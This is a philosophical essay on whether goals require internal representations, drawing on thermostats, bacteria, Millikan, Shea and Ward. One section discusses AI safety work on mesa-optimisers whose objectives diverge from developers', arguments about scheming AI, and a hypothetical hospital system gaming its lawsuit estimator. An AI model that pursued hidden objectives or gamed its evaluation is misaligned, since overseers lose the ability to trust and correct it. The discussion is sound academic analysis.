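A fixed routine is a harder case. Suppose another machine dials every number from 000 to 999 in order and cannot detect whether the door has opened. It will open the safe whatever the combination is, and then carry on dialling. So it succeeds from many starting points without responding to anything. Soares could reply that the thousand combinations are one kind of obstacle, and that a jammed dial would defeat the machine. But an engineer could add a routine for jammed dials, and another for the next problem she foresaw. Soares accepts that wanting comes in degrees, so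 he could say that each routine adds a little.

Another machine dials at random but stops when the door opens. Each attempt has one chance in a thousand, so the chance of opening the safe within 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. Every success is partly luck, yet this machine seems closer to trying than the one that works through the numbers in order, because what it does depends on whether it has succeeded. Soares's definition doesn't include this difference, and it would rank the orderly machine higher if we counted only how quickly and reliably the two open safes.

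Mistakes raise another difficulty. A woman may walk past her keys because she takes them for her husband's. She still wants her keys, but her behaviour expresses that want only in combination with what she believes. If we then define her belief by how she would behave given what she wants, our definitions are circular. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, discusses a standard way to avoid this, the Ramsey sentence. With it, we define beliefs and desires together by stating that there are states which interact with each other, and with perception and behaviour, in the required ways, without first calling any of them a belief or a desire. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use this method too, but only if their sentence can refer to whatever underlies the person's dispositions to behave. That reintroduces inner states, though the sentence doesn't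 specify what they are made of.

Soares avoids the circle by mentioning only outcomes and obstacles, but he then has to treat the woman's mistake as another obstacle, like a locked door. His sense of "wanting" also doesn't cover someone who tries and always fails. Earlier attempts to define goals by behaviour failed because of the same problem.

### Thermostats and language models

The psychologist Michael Tomasello treats feedback as central to agency but requires more than a thermostat provides. In *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) says that some organisms evolved as feedback control systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their behaviour is effective. A thermostat has only one means of reaching its set temperature, so it has no such decisions to make. *The Evolution of Agency* traces goal-directed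 agency in our own ancestry to early vertebrates and intentional agency to early mammals. OpenEvo's *Tomasello’s Feedback Control Model for understanding the evolution of agency* also lists animate actors that aren't agents, which would presumably include Burge's paramecium.

Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency* attributes to Michael Tomasello's *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025) the view that thermostats have something language models lack. It explains that a thermostat pursues a goal autonomously, whereas a language model merely responds to prompts. But the You On AI Field Guide's *Michael Tomasello*, on the same website, attributes nearly the opposite view to him, that language models are more like thermostats than like biological agents. The paper's abstract mentions neither thermostats nor language models. It suggests that AI research could learn from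 the increasingly complex forms of agency that evolved in the animals leading to humans. The conflicting summaries are poor evidence that Tomasello holds either view.

*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a thermostat has a sensor and a switch, while a language model by itself has no interface with the world. Usually a person provides one by typing a question and deciding what to do with the answer. But some systems give a model direct access to a computer or the internet, so the contrast with a thermostat applies only to the model on its own.

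*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) also contrasts how brains and such systems come about. Brains are optimised for feedback control of the body, with prediction as a by-product, whereas developers first train a language model to predict text and only later fit it for control with tools and surrounding software. The paper argues that the boundary between the model and this software is a bottleneck for control. This may be a good reason to expect such agents to work less smoothly than animals, but it doesn't show that they can't try, since a system's history needn't determine what it can do now.

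Suppose one of these systems has the task of making a program pass its tests. The model writes a change, the software runs the tests, and the model receives the error messages and writes another change. The system is closer than a thermostat is to the woman looking for her keys, in that it can use different means and stops when the tests pass. It is less clear what would be doing the trying. Only the model works out what to change, but it needs the software to run the tests and return the results. If anything here is trying to make the tests pass, it is the model and the software together.

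## Must a goal be represented to be pursued?

The coding system's task at least exists as a sentence that somebody typed, but nobody has found a part of a bacterium that represents its destination. If having a goal requires representing it, bacteria probably have no goals, and biologists who say they do are speaking figuratively.

The argument for the requirement draws on several points from the debate about purpose:

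1. A system can pursue something that is absent or doesn't exist.
2. A system's behaviour can lead to several outcomes when only one of them is its goal.
3. Whatever makes an outcome the system's goal must help to cause the behaviour before the outcome occurs.
4. A system with a goal can change what it does when it learns something or acquires another goal.
5. Only an internal state that represents the outcome could explain all of this.
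6. Therefore, a system must represent its goal in order to have one.

The first four premises are true of the woman looking for her keys, but it isn't clear that they are true of everything with a goal. A torpedo that steers by sound can't pursue a silent ship, and it won't turn away if the ship turns out to be friendly. Unless every system with a goal has the abilities in premises 1 and 4, the argument shows at most that systems with those abilities represent their goals. A defender could say that the torpedo has only a tendency rather than a goal because it lacks those abilities, but this assumes much of what the argument was supposed to prove.

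Premise 5 is also open to doubt. A cat that is ready to pounce on any small moving thing could wait at an empty hole without representing a mouse. A representation would determine whether the cat was after a mouse or a bowl of cream, but only if something determined what it represented. And premise 3 requires only a present cause, which could be a chemical or a bent strip of metal rather than a representation.

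### Desires and programs

According to Okasha, Andrew Woodfield held that our core concept of having a goal involves wanting to achieve it, and that we also have a broader concept, which applies to any process that results from an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. Whether a bacterium could have a goal in the broader sense depends on how close the analogy has to be.

Frederick Adams proposed a theory in 1979 that relies less on desire. He held that a goal-directed system has an internal state that represents its goal, receives feedback about its present state, and uses that feedback to reduce the difference between its present state and the goal. A thermostat seems to meet these conditions if its dial represents a temperature.

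Mayr held that an evolved program guides a goal-directed process to an endpoint, where it stops. The program needn't resemble a desire, and because it exists before the process begins, the endpoint doesn't have to act backwards in time. Some programs are closed, with fixed genetic instructions, while others are open, so learning can modify them. Mayr thought that the mechanism that starts such a process is what matters, and that feedback only makes the process more precise. He reserved the word "purposive" for behaviour that a mental representation of the goal produces. On his account, a salmon can therefore have the goal of reaching the stream where it hatched without mentally representing it.

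Nagel objected that the knee reflex follows a program but has no goal. Mayr could exclude the reflex because it is automatic, but Nagel thought that consistently excluding automatic processes would also exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include. Calling some programs "open" also doesn't answer Okasha's objection that what genes do often depends on conditions outside them.

Okasha proposes keeping the inner state and dropping the program. Biologists need the notion of representation anyway, he says, and it explains why conscious human purposes belong with other goals, since a conscious thought of a goal is one kind of representation. But his support for representations is tentative. If they are missing from goal-directed processes, or pick out the wrong ones, he thinks we should conclude that these processes don't form a natural kind. That claim is weaker than the argument's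 conclusion, because it could be true even if much of what biologists call goal-directed involves no representation.

### Combining goals

Premise 4 is probably the best reason to posit a representation. Abel and Ho point out that goals combine with other goals and with knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston Marathon and avoid injury will go on practice runs but lengthen them gradually.

They argue that an agent can't get this result by combining the behaviours themselves. In their example, a rat might want a big cheese and a small blue one, or the big cheese and a small pink one. The big cheese is ten metres straight ahead. Halfway there, the blue cheese lies two metres to the left and the pink one two metres to the right. The rat's best route bends left for the first goal and right for the second. If it averages the two routes, it walks straight to the big cheese and misses both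 small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a route.

A simpler rule would also work here, though. Suppose the rat always goes to the nearest cheese it can smell. The small cheeses are each about 5.4 metres away at the start, so it goes to one of them, say the blue. The pink is then four metres away and the big cheese 5.4, so it eats the pink next and the big cheese last. It has taken the best route without representing the combined goal. To show that the rat combines goals, we would need to arrange the cheeses so that going to the nearest one is a mistake.

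The form of a representation also limits which goals it can express. In reinforcement learning, a reward function usually represents the goal by assigning a number to each experience, and the agent tries to maximise the total. Abel and Ho report a theorem from 2021 that some sets of acceptable behaviour have no matching reward function if the reward depends only on the latest state. Suppose, for example, that a messenger passes through two rooms and must turn the same way in both. Let turning left or right earn *a* or *b* in the first room, and *c* or *d* in the second. We want both acceptable routes, worth *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, to score higher than both unacceptable ones, worth *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. But

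(*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*) = (*a* + *d*) + (*b* + *c*),

so this is impossible. A reward that took the earlier turn into account would solve the problem. A person can easily have the goal of turning the same way twice, so if people represent their goals, they don't represent all of them as rewards of the simpler kind.

Abel and Ho add that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the numbers but leaves the agent preferring the same behaviour, and they think the numbers get their meaning from these preferences. This somewhat supports the other side of the debate, because even if a goal is a representation, what it represents may depend on which behaviour it favours.

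### Tadpoles, appetite and fear

Nagel's main counterexample to Woodfield was a tadpole developing into a frog, which he took to be a clear case of a goal-directed process. If anything in the tadpole represents the frog, it is presumably some complex of genetic material, and Nagel saw no useful sense in which such material resembles a desire or a belief.

Okasha agrees that growing into a frog isn't much like deliberately pursuing a goal. But the genome might represent a frog without resembling a desire, just as an architect's drawing represents a house. Okasha notes that some people have argued that genes represent an organism's traits, though this is more controversial than the claim that brain states represent the world. Woodfield could also deny that the tadpole has a goal. This may be a small concession, since Okasha observes that we learn nothing about how a salmon finds its stream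 from knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog.

Wajnerman Paz (2018), in *Emotion Regulation and Goal-Directedness*, makes a similar argument about emotions. The psychologist James Gross describes emotion regulation as a process that compares an emotion's current state with a represented target and then acts to close the gap. Regulation seems to require a purpose. If a passer-by happens to tread on a spider that is frightening someone, the fear subsides, but nobody has regulated it. Wajnerman Paz accepts that regulation requires a purpose but argues that the purpose needn't involve a representation.

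One of Wajnerman Paz's examples is satiety, which depends partly on the effect of leptin on appetite. Another is habituation, in which a stimulus that at first frightens an animal has less effect as it recurs. In some species, repeated stimulation reduces the flow of calcium into the endings of a sensory neuron, which then triggers the motor neurons less effectively. Wajnerman Paz says that both processes can be fully described as interactions between chemicals, and that neither involves a representation of a goal.

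This doesn't follow from the chemistry alone, because a chemical description of the woman's brain as she looks for her keys wouldn't show that she had no thought of them. Habituation also may not have a goal. A muscle responds less after repeated use too, and we don't conclude that it was aiming at rest. The fear response weakens, but we would need a reason to think the process is directed at a particular level of fear.

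Wajnerman Paz has a better argument, which compares two thermostats. One stores the room's temperature as a number in computer memory and follows an instruction to turn on the burner if that number is below 20. The other has a metal strip that bends as the air cools and opens a fuel valve. In the first thermostat, we can distinguish the data from the procedure that uses them. In the second, the bend might carry information about the temperature, but it is part of the mechanism that opens the valve, and no further process reads it. He concludes that the strip regulates the room's temperature without representing anything.

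By this standard, however, the computer doesn't represent its goal either. The number in its memory is the current temperature, while the 20 is part of the instruction. We could move the 20 to a second place in memory, where other instructions could read it or change it. The thermostat would still keep the room at the same temperature, but it would now have a separate state that could combine with others, as premise 4 requires. For instance, a program could lower the 20 to 16 at night, or raise it when visitors were coming.

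### A surrounding field

Another possibility is that the direction comes from outside the system. *Teleology*, a web page by the biologist Daniel McShea, proposes that every goal-directed system consists of an entity moving within a larger field that directs it. A homing torpedo moves within the sound coming from a ship, and a cell migrating through an embryo moves within chemical gradients. The field accounts for plasticity because it directs the torpedo from wherever it starts, and for persistence because it is still there when the torpedo goes astray. McShea adds that the entity needs some freedom to wander, since otherwise it would have no errors to recover from.

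This fits *E. coli* well, but the field can't determine the goal by itself. If one bacterium is attracted to a chemical and another is repelled by it, the same gradient sends them in opposite directions. McShea could say that a field directs only things that are organised to respond to it. The two bacteria would then have different goals because they are organised differently, though they needn't represent different things.

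The lost keys are a harder case, because no field from them reaches the woman. McShea suggests, while saying that he is speculating, that wants are themselves fields, which surround and direct our thoughts. On his way to post a letter, he might pick up the newspaper, take a phone call and follow a detour, but he still arrives because the want persists. We would also need to know what makes it a want to go to the post office instead of the shop next door. A state that persists while its object is out of reach, and guides a person towards that object in particular, is very like a representation.

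Barandiaran and Rama have a similar problem. They describe goals as transient attractors, states that an agent's interaction with its surroundings tends towards for a time. In their example, a party guest keeps looking for ginger ale after finding none in the fridge or the pantry. If no ginger ale is left anywhere, they still have to explain what makes ginger ale the thing he is looking for.

### Implicit and explicit goals

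Distinguishing two kinds of goal-directedness could reduce the disagreement. Wajnerman Paz adopts the philosopher Trestman's term "implicit goal-directedness" for a kind that consists in how a system produces its results and, unlike explicit goal-directedness, doesn't require the system to represent a goal. Gross uses "implicit" differently, for regulation that runs automatically and without awareness. Such regulation might still depend on an unconscious representation of a goal, and would then be implicit in Gross's sense but not in Trestman's.

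The two kinds can conflict in one person. A dieter may intend to lose ten kilograms while changes in her appetite and energy expenditure return her to her old weight. It seems natural to say that her body has a different goal from hers.

Wajnerman Paz accepts that representations cause some goal-directed behaviour, and even that the two might reliably occur together. He denies only that being goal-directed consists in having a representation. Someone who thinks that all goals are explicit could accept everything he says about appetite and still refuse to call its result a goal. They disagree about whether the body's tendency and the dieter's intention have enough in common to count as two kinds of goal. The tendency explains why she keeps regaining weight despite different diets, but it couldn't explain how she might aim at something impossible, such as squaring the circle.

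### Two ways to play noughts and crosses

Systems with and without a represented goal can behave alike for a long time. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses the minimax algorithm, which works through the program's possible moves, its opponent's replies and so on to the end of the game, then chooses the move with the best result it can guarantee. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. If the table contains the moves that the minimax program would choose, the two programs play identically.

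Suppose the rules are reversed, so that three in a row loses. Crosses have the left and middle squares of the top row, noughts have the centre and the square to its left, and it is crosses' turn. Under the old rules, both programs would complete the top row and win. Under the new rules, the table still completes the row and loses. The minimax program uses the new rules and plays elsewhere, for example in the bottom left corner, from which it can force at least a draw. Shah thinks the minimax program looks as if it is trying to win, while the table does not.

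The minimax program has an advantage over the table partly because it can read the rules. If we gave the table a second set of entries and a signal for which rules apply, it would cope with the reversal too. It would still fail if we changed the rules so that the first player to occupy three corners wins, but we could add entries for that as well. For any finite list of rule changes, a large enough table could match the minimax program. So adapting to a new rule is good evidence of a represented goal only when it is unlikely that someone prepared the system for that rule.

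In the discussion of Shah's post, one participant argues that the table does involve a goal, which belongs to whatever created or specified the table. Another agrees but adds that this goal needn't be inside the system. If we computed the table with minimax, the calculation used a representation of the winning condition, which the finished table doesn't contain. Similarly, the designer of the engineer's missile had a goal that the missile did not pursue.

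Shah doesn't think searching for the best action is either necessary or sufficient for having a goal. A program might search for actions whose names begin with the letter A, which hardly seems like pursuing a goal. He also says that people are goal-directed even though they have no goal built into their brains for choosing actions. People may lack a single permanent goal of this kind, but the woman could still represent the keys while she looks for them and something else afterwards.

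### The robot that shoots at blue

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) describes a robot that moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser wherever the camera detects enough blue. Someone watching it would probably say that its goal is to destroy blue objects. But if a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots at the hologram and ignores the projector. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it doesn't resist, and then it shoots at yellow things. Even if the robot had a separate intelligent module that understood holograms, it would still shoot at them, because the module has no influence on the laser. Alexander concludes that the robot merely carries out its program and isn't minimising anything.

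We could say instead that the robot is a control system whose set-point is no blue, and that holograms are disturbances it can't overcome. A thermostat also fails if someone holds a candle under its sensor. But it's hard to say whether the robot's goal is to have no blue objects, to have no blue in the image, or simply to fire at whatever looks blue. The robot never tries to get rid of blue by any other means, so the last description may be the most accurate.

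In a comment on Alexander's post, Wei Dai imagines a second robot that behaves in the same way but represents the world as a grid of coloured cells. It predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and it assigns a negative value to blue cells. This robot has an explicit goal and chooses shots to achieve it, yet it also wastes its laser on holograms. So the wasted shots don't show that a robot lacks a represented goal, because it may have one but a poor model of the world.

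We could tell the robots apart by giving them relevant new knowledge. Suppose we improve the second robot's grid so that it includes projectors and predicts that shooting one will remove the blue cells in front of it. The robot should then shoot the projector without any change to its goal. The first robot has nowhere to store this information, so we would have to write a new rule for firing at projectors to get the same result. Abel and Ho regard this ability to combine a goal with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Experimenters test for it in animals by changing the value of a reward.

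The second robot's goal is less clear. The robot represents blue cells, but the world doesn't consist of coloured cells. Repainting its grid without changing anything outside would achieve the goal if the goal concerns the grid, but not if it concerns whatever the grid stands for. The robot's explicit representation doesn't settle which of these the goal concerns.

### Objectives and dispositions

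Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether an explicit objective is what matters. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes having a purpose from pursuing a goal, since training may optimise a system for some task without making the system itself optimise for anything. It calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The minimax player is an optimiser on this definition, but the lookup table is not, even if optimisation produced it.

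*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimiser as a system that searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The paper uses this definition to study a particular risk. Training is itself an optimiser, because it searches for settings of a system that score well on the developers' objective. If training produces a system that is also an optimiser, called a mesa-optimiser, that system's objective may differ from the developers'. The definition is useful for asking when this happens, but it doesn't show that every goal must be represented, because it makes representation part of what counts as an optimiser.

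In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) defend goal reductionism, the view that an AI system learns a collection of habits that different situations activate, and that attributing a goal to it is a way of classifying the resulting behaviour. They reject goal realism, which treats a goal as a separate thing inside the system that explains its behaviour. They argue that a separate "goal slot", whose contents one could replace without changing the rest of the system, would be inefficient because the system would have to retain information useful only for goals it didn't have. They also point out that developers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained parts.

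These are reasons to expect that trained systems won't have goal slots, but they don't show that a system with a goal slot would lack a goal. Training a system as a whole also doesn't rule out separate parts, since natural selection acts on whole animals and they still have distinct hearts and livers.

Belrose and Pope also argue that even a system with an explicit objective may not be well described as pursuing it. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to propose several plans for an operation. A second program, trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system searches and has an explicit objective, so it seems to meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Yet Belrose and Pope argue that its behaviour may not be well described as minimising lawsuits. If it had very many plans to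 choose from, it might pick one that exploits a flaw in the estimates, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate.

Someone who believes in represented goals can reply that the system's objective was always to get a low estimate, which it does, and that it was a mistake to describe the objective as avoiding lawsuits. Belrose and Pope would answer that we still can't predict much about what the system will do, because its choice also depends on which plans the language model proposes. That is true, but we can't predict where the woman will look for her keys either, unless we know where she thinks they might be as well as that she wants them. If having a represented goal required that we could predict behaviour from the goal alone, people wouldn't have represented goals either.

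Belrose and Pope also argue that goals supervene on behaviour, which means an agent's goal can't change without a change in what it would do in some possible situation. Otherwise, they say, a goal could change without any practical consequences. A goal realist can accept this premise, since changing a goal that causes behaviour should change the behaviour in some situation. Similarly, it may be impossible to change an illness without changing its symptoms in some circumstances, but this doesn't make the illness a way of classifying symptoms. They concede that their argument isn't conclusive, because someone might reduce goals directly to brain states.

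The two blue-shooting robots also make it hard to say what counts as a possible situation. With their present equipment, they might behave identically wherever we put them. Their behaviour differs only when we improve the second robot's model of the world. If that improvement counts as a new situation, the robot's represented goal makes a difference to its behaviour. If it counts as changing the robot, the two could represent different things yet behave identically in every situation. The difference would still matter to an engineer, who could redirect the second robot by changing the value it assigns to blue cells.

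Belrose and Pope's case against predictions of scheming AI doesn't depend on settling this. They mainly dispute the argument that training is likely to produce schemers because more possible goals lead to scheming than to good behaviour. Belrose later said that their attack on goal realism was "an argument in the alternative", for readers who still thought such counting could work. Someone could therefore reject the counting argument and still think that the second robot, unlike the first, has a goal inside it.

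## What makes an internal state a representation of a goal?

If a blue-shooting robot can have a goal inside it, perhaps a thermostat has one too, in the position of its dial. Turning the dial up makes the room warmer, but thick curtains also keep a room warmer, and nobody thinks that curtains represent a temperature. If the dial represents 20 °C, it must do more than help the room reach that temperature.

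Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, says that anyone who calls a state a representation has to explain how it functions as one in a physical system. He calls this the job description challenge. He thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on a different question, which is why a representation has one content instead of another. He argues that many of the states neuroscientists call representations merely respond to one thing and affect another, and that "relay circuits" or "causal mediators" would be better names for them. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, reports two of Ramsey's examples of things that don't represent. The immune system reacts reliably to infections without representing them, and a doorstop stops a door without representing the command to stop there.

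### How things are and how they are to be

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that a list of groceries might be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a shopping list, and in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, calls the shopping list's content directive, because it concerns how things are to be, and the inventory's content descriptive, because it concerns how things are. The words could be the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in how somebody uses them.

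The philosopher Nicholas Shea, who published a theory of content in 2018, applies the same idea to the place cells in a rat's brain, which fire when the rat is at particular locations. Suppose the rat compares the cell for its present location with the cell for the next location on its route, and moves to reduce the difference. The same cell would then have descriptive content when the rat's senses activated it and directive content when it served as a target. We couldn't tell which content it had just by recording that it fired.

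If a thermostat's dial has any content, that content is directive, since we don't call a dial set to 20 °C in a 16 °C room inaccurate. A sensor that reads 18 °C in the same room is inaccurate, so its content would be descriptive.

Some signals seem both to describe a situation and to direct a response. When a hen finds food, she gives a call that brings her chicks running. Millikan takes the call to mean both that there is food here and that the chicks are to come and eat it. She names such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. They are simpler than a separate belief and desire, because the chick runs in direct response to the call, without having to infer what to do from the fact that there is food and the aim of eating. Millikan thinks that human intentions are probably pushmi-pullyu representations too. A woman's intention to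 search the hall for her keys gets her to the hall and lets her plan around the fact that she will be there.

One could treat the closing of a thermostat's switch in the same way, as meaning both that the room is too cold and that the heater should come on. Whatever makes a bacterium tumble might likewise mean both that conditions are getting worse and that the cell should tumble. But tumbling is only a means of reaching food, so even if the bacterium has a state with directive content, that state needn't represent where the bacterium should end up.

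Some theories may also attribute directive content to too many representations. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that theories like Millikan's imply that every representation is a pushmi-pullyu representation. The belief that it is raining, for instance, has to help produce some range of behaviour, such as taking an umbrella or staying at home, so it would seem to direct the believer to do one or another of these things. Shea replies that such a loose collection of alternatives is unlikely to explain why any particular behaviour succeeds, so his theory doesn't include it in the belief's content.

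### Indicating what isn't yet so

The philosopher Fred Dretske based his theory of content on information. Bechtel explains in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that the mercury in a thermometer carries information about temperature because its height varies reliably with it. For Dretske, carrying information isn't enough for representation, because a representation can be wrong. The state must also have the function of carrying that information. It acquires this function when it is selected for some use because of what it indicates. If the state later occurs without the condition it is supposed to indicate, it misrepresents.

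This account works well for the thermostat's sensor but badly for its dial. The dial's position doesn't vary with the temperature of the room, and its setting matters most when the room isn't at 20 °C. The position does vary with what the householder wants, so it might indicate that she wants 20 °C, but that is descriptive content about her, not directive content about the room. If the manufacturer had fixed every dial at 20, the position wouldn't even indicate what she wants.

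The cell that holds a molecule X at a level of μ/θ has the same problem. It makes one controller molecule at a rate that depends on the amount of X, so that rate could indicate the amount. It makes the other at the rate μ, which is constant and so can't carry information about anything that varies.

A plan isn't an indicator of its own success either. The woman plans to find her keys because she doesn't have them. If she never found them, we would more naturally say that she failed to carry out her plan than that the plan was false. But if the plan indicated that she would soon have them, it would be false, like a bad weather forecast. Dretske may still be right about how states indicate facts, but we also need a theory of how they set goals.

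Millikan rejects the emphasis on information even for descriptive content. According to a Metapsychology review of her book *Varieties of Meaning*, she thinks Dretske wrongly assumes that the mechanisms that produce representations have the purpose of producing natural signs. Bechtel supports her with the example of a radiation alarm that only ever gives false alarms, because there is never a leak. Its alarms would still represent leaks because of what people use them for. This helps explain how a state can represent a goal, since that state may also never coincide with what it represents.

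### What the user of a state does with it

Millikan applies the theory of selected effects to human products as well as living things, and on her version a thing can have a function that earlier examples of it rarely performed. Most blinks don't keep anything out of the eye, but the few that do are enough to explain why animals still have the reflex. A representation is directive if it has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they produce the condition it represents. Most desires may never be satisfied, and some, such as the desire to square the circle, perhaps can't be. Millikan holds that they are still directive, because the systems that make and use desires have survived by sometimes satisfying them.

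According to Millikan, a completely new desire can have a function even though it has no history. She compares it to a chameleon's colour. The mechanism in the chameleon's skin has the function of matching the animal's colour to its surroundings, which hides it from predators. If the chameleon sits on something no chameleon has sat on before, its new colour pattern also has the function of hiding it, because the mechanism produced the pattern in the normal way. Similarly, a desire to climb Mount Everest backwards can get its function from the general mechanisms that form and act on desires.

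This account fits the dial. Manufacturers keep making thermostats with dials because turning the dial to a number usually makes the device bring the room to about that temperature. The position marked 20 gets its function from this general arrangement, as the chameleon's new pattern does. So a dial set to 20 directs the thermostat to make the room 20 °C, even when the heater is broken.

The cell is a less clear case. *E. coli* probably still has the enzymes that add and remove methyl groups partly because they return its receptors to their resting activity. But the cell has no general mechanism that sets different rates to produce different resting levels. It seems enough to say that the enzymes have the function of keeping activity at the resting level, without adding that their rates together direct the cell to that level.

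The woman's plan to look in yesterday's coat fits the theory best because, even if the plan is new, the ability to make plans has long helped people get what they planned for.

Ramsey could still ask what calling the dial a representation adds. An accidental copy of the thermostat, with no history of design or manufacture, would heat the room in the same way. Rupert (2018) reports that Dan Hutto and Erik Myin make a general objection of this kind, that in naturalistic theories of content the supposed representations never contribute *as* representations. Millikan could reply that the history explains why there are thermostats at all, and why a room at 16 °C counts as a failure. This seems right, but she would be conceding that the dial's content doesn't help explain how the heating comes on tonight.

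### Content that explains success

Shea ties content more closely to how a system works now. He begins with outcomes that a system produces robustly, across a range of circumstances, and that have become stable through evolution, through learning or by helping an organism survive. He then asks which relations between internal states and the world explain how the system produces those outcomes. A state has descriptive content if the explanation depends on some condition already holding when the state occurs, and directive content if the explanation is that the state brings the condition about. A state that directs an animal to get sugar, for example, would be useless if the animal already had it.

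Shea applies this to devices that compare two states and act until the states match. If one state correlates with how things are and the other with the result the device tends to produce, the first has descriptive content and the second directive content. A thermostat is such a device, and its dial represents a temperature to be reached if we count design as a way for outcomes to become stable.

That temperature may not be 20 °C. Under proportional control, a room with its dial at 20 might settle at 18 °C in freezing weather. Suppose the householder knows nothing about control theory and has turned the dial until she was comfortable. She is comfortable because this position of the dial produces about 18 °C, so on Shea's theory the position arguably represents about 18 °C, even though the manufacturer printed 20 beside it.

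Shea's discussion of an example from Christopher Peacocke suggests that the printed number would matter if the dial had a second use. Peacocke imagined a creature that represents a predator 30 feet away as being only 20 feet away, and survives better because it runs faster. Shea objects that if the state only makes the creature run, and running at that speed is best when the predator is 30 feet away, we have no reason to say that the state represents 20 feet. We would have a reason if the creature also used the state to aim stones, and they landed 20 feet away. Similarly, if the householder read the dial to tell her guests how warm the house would be, that use would favour saying that the setting represents 20 °C.

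In the cell, μ is constant, so it can't correlate with different levels of X. If an engineer made several strains with different values of μ, the strains with a higher μ would hold X at a higher level. But it is odd to say that a cell represents a target because other cells have different targets.

Shea's theory can distinguish people's aims from their means. He describes a system that has one directive state for getting sugar and another for moving the right hand to a certain point. The woman's plan likewise includes having her keys and putting her hand in the coat pocket. But Shea intends his theory mainly for processes in the brain that aren't themselves thoughts of the whole person, and he allows that beliefs and desires may need a more sophisticated theory.

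### One outcome, several ways to reach it

Ward thinks theories of representation have paid too little attention to directive states, and proposes a test for them. A directive state is a representation, on this view, if and only if it makes a specific contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. Some states merely trigger behaviour. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but we don't have to say that the neuron commands the muscle to contract, because it has only one way of making that happen. By contrast, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex might lead to grasping with different fingers, or along a different path, depending on the object and the position of the hand.

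"Specific" means roughly that small changes in the state cause small changes in the outcome. The parts of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced while she throws a ball don't represent throwing, because balance contributes to almost everything she does. The state also needn't actually produce different behaviours. A monkey that has always grasped in the same way can still represent grasping if the same state would have made it use other fingers after an injury.

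The test gives a reasonable answer to Ramsey. We can explain what a state does by calling it a cause if it always produces the same behaviour, but if it produces whichever behaviour leads to a certain outcome, we explain more by saying that it represents that outcome. The test also offers some protection against the circular reasoning that Hommel (2021) warns psychologists about in *GOALIATH*. They see behaviour that makes sense if it has a goal, infer that something in the head must be that goal, and then use it to explain the behaviour. Ward requires that a particular state produce the different behaviours, and we can investigate whether one does.

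The woman's plan passes easily, since it can send her to the hall table, the coat or the fridge. In the cell, the constant production of one controller molecule seems to affect X in only one way, by promoting X's production. The dial of an ordinary thermostat also has only one way of warming the room. But suppose the householder connects an air conditioner to the same dial. The dial can now bring the room to 20 °C by heating or by cooling, so it seems to become a representation although the dial itself has not changed. Ward could accept this, since on this view representing is a role in a system, and the system has changed.

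It is harder to say when behaviours are different. The heater works harder on a freezing day than on a milder one, and if these count as two behaviours, the ordinary dial passes the test after all. Ward raises the same problem about a heart that beats 80 or 90 times a minute, and suggests two answers. The purpose of the explanation might decide which differences matter, but then a state could be a representation for one purpose and not for another. Or behaviours might count as different only if the system that uses the representation treats them differently. Ward admits that this could be circular, because we might have to use that system's constant response both to distinguish the behaviours and to test whether the state represents anything.

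### Watt's governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that a system can control something very well without any representations. His example was the Watt governor, whose weighted arms partly close a steam engine's valve as the engine speeds up. He wanted cognitive scientists to consider it as a model for the mind, in place of the digital computer.

Van Gelder described a computational governor that would do the same job as Watt's by following instructions. It measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change and then how far to move the valve, moves it, and starts again. In Watt's governor, the arms rise and fall continuously and the valve moves with them, without any of these steps.

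Van Gelder argues that the angle of the governor's arms doesn't represent the speed of the engine. He points out that people ordinarily explain the governor without mentioning representation, and that a correlation between angle and speed wouldn't be enough to make one represent the other. He adds that the correlation is poor anyway, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed is changing. His main objection is that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, which is a subtler relationship than one standing for the other.

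Bechtel disagrees. The valve can't respond directly to the engine's speed, so Watt added arms that convert the speed into an angle, which a mechanical linkage can use to move the valve. The explanation of how the governor works therefore relies on the angle standing in for the speed, even if the word "representation" never appears in it. Bechtel agrees that correlation alone doesn't make the angle a representation, but says that correlation together with the valve's use of the angle does. The arms lag behind changes in speed, but this means only that they sometimes misrepresent it slightly. The angle also affects the speed, but a state can represent something that it affects.

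These are good answers to the points about lag and mutual influence. The disagreement about explanation is harder to settle, because Ramsey could accept everything Bechtel says about the arms and still call them a relay.

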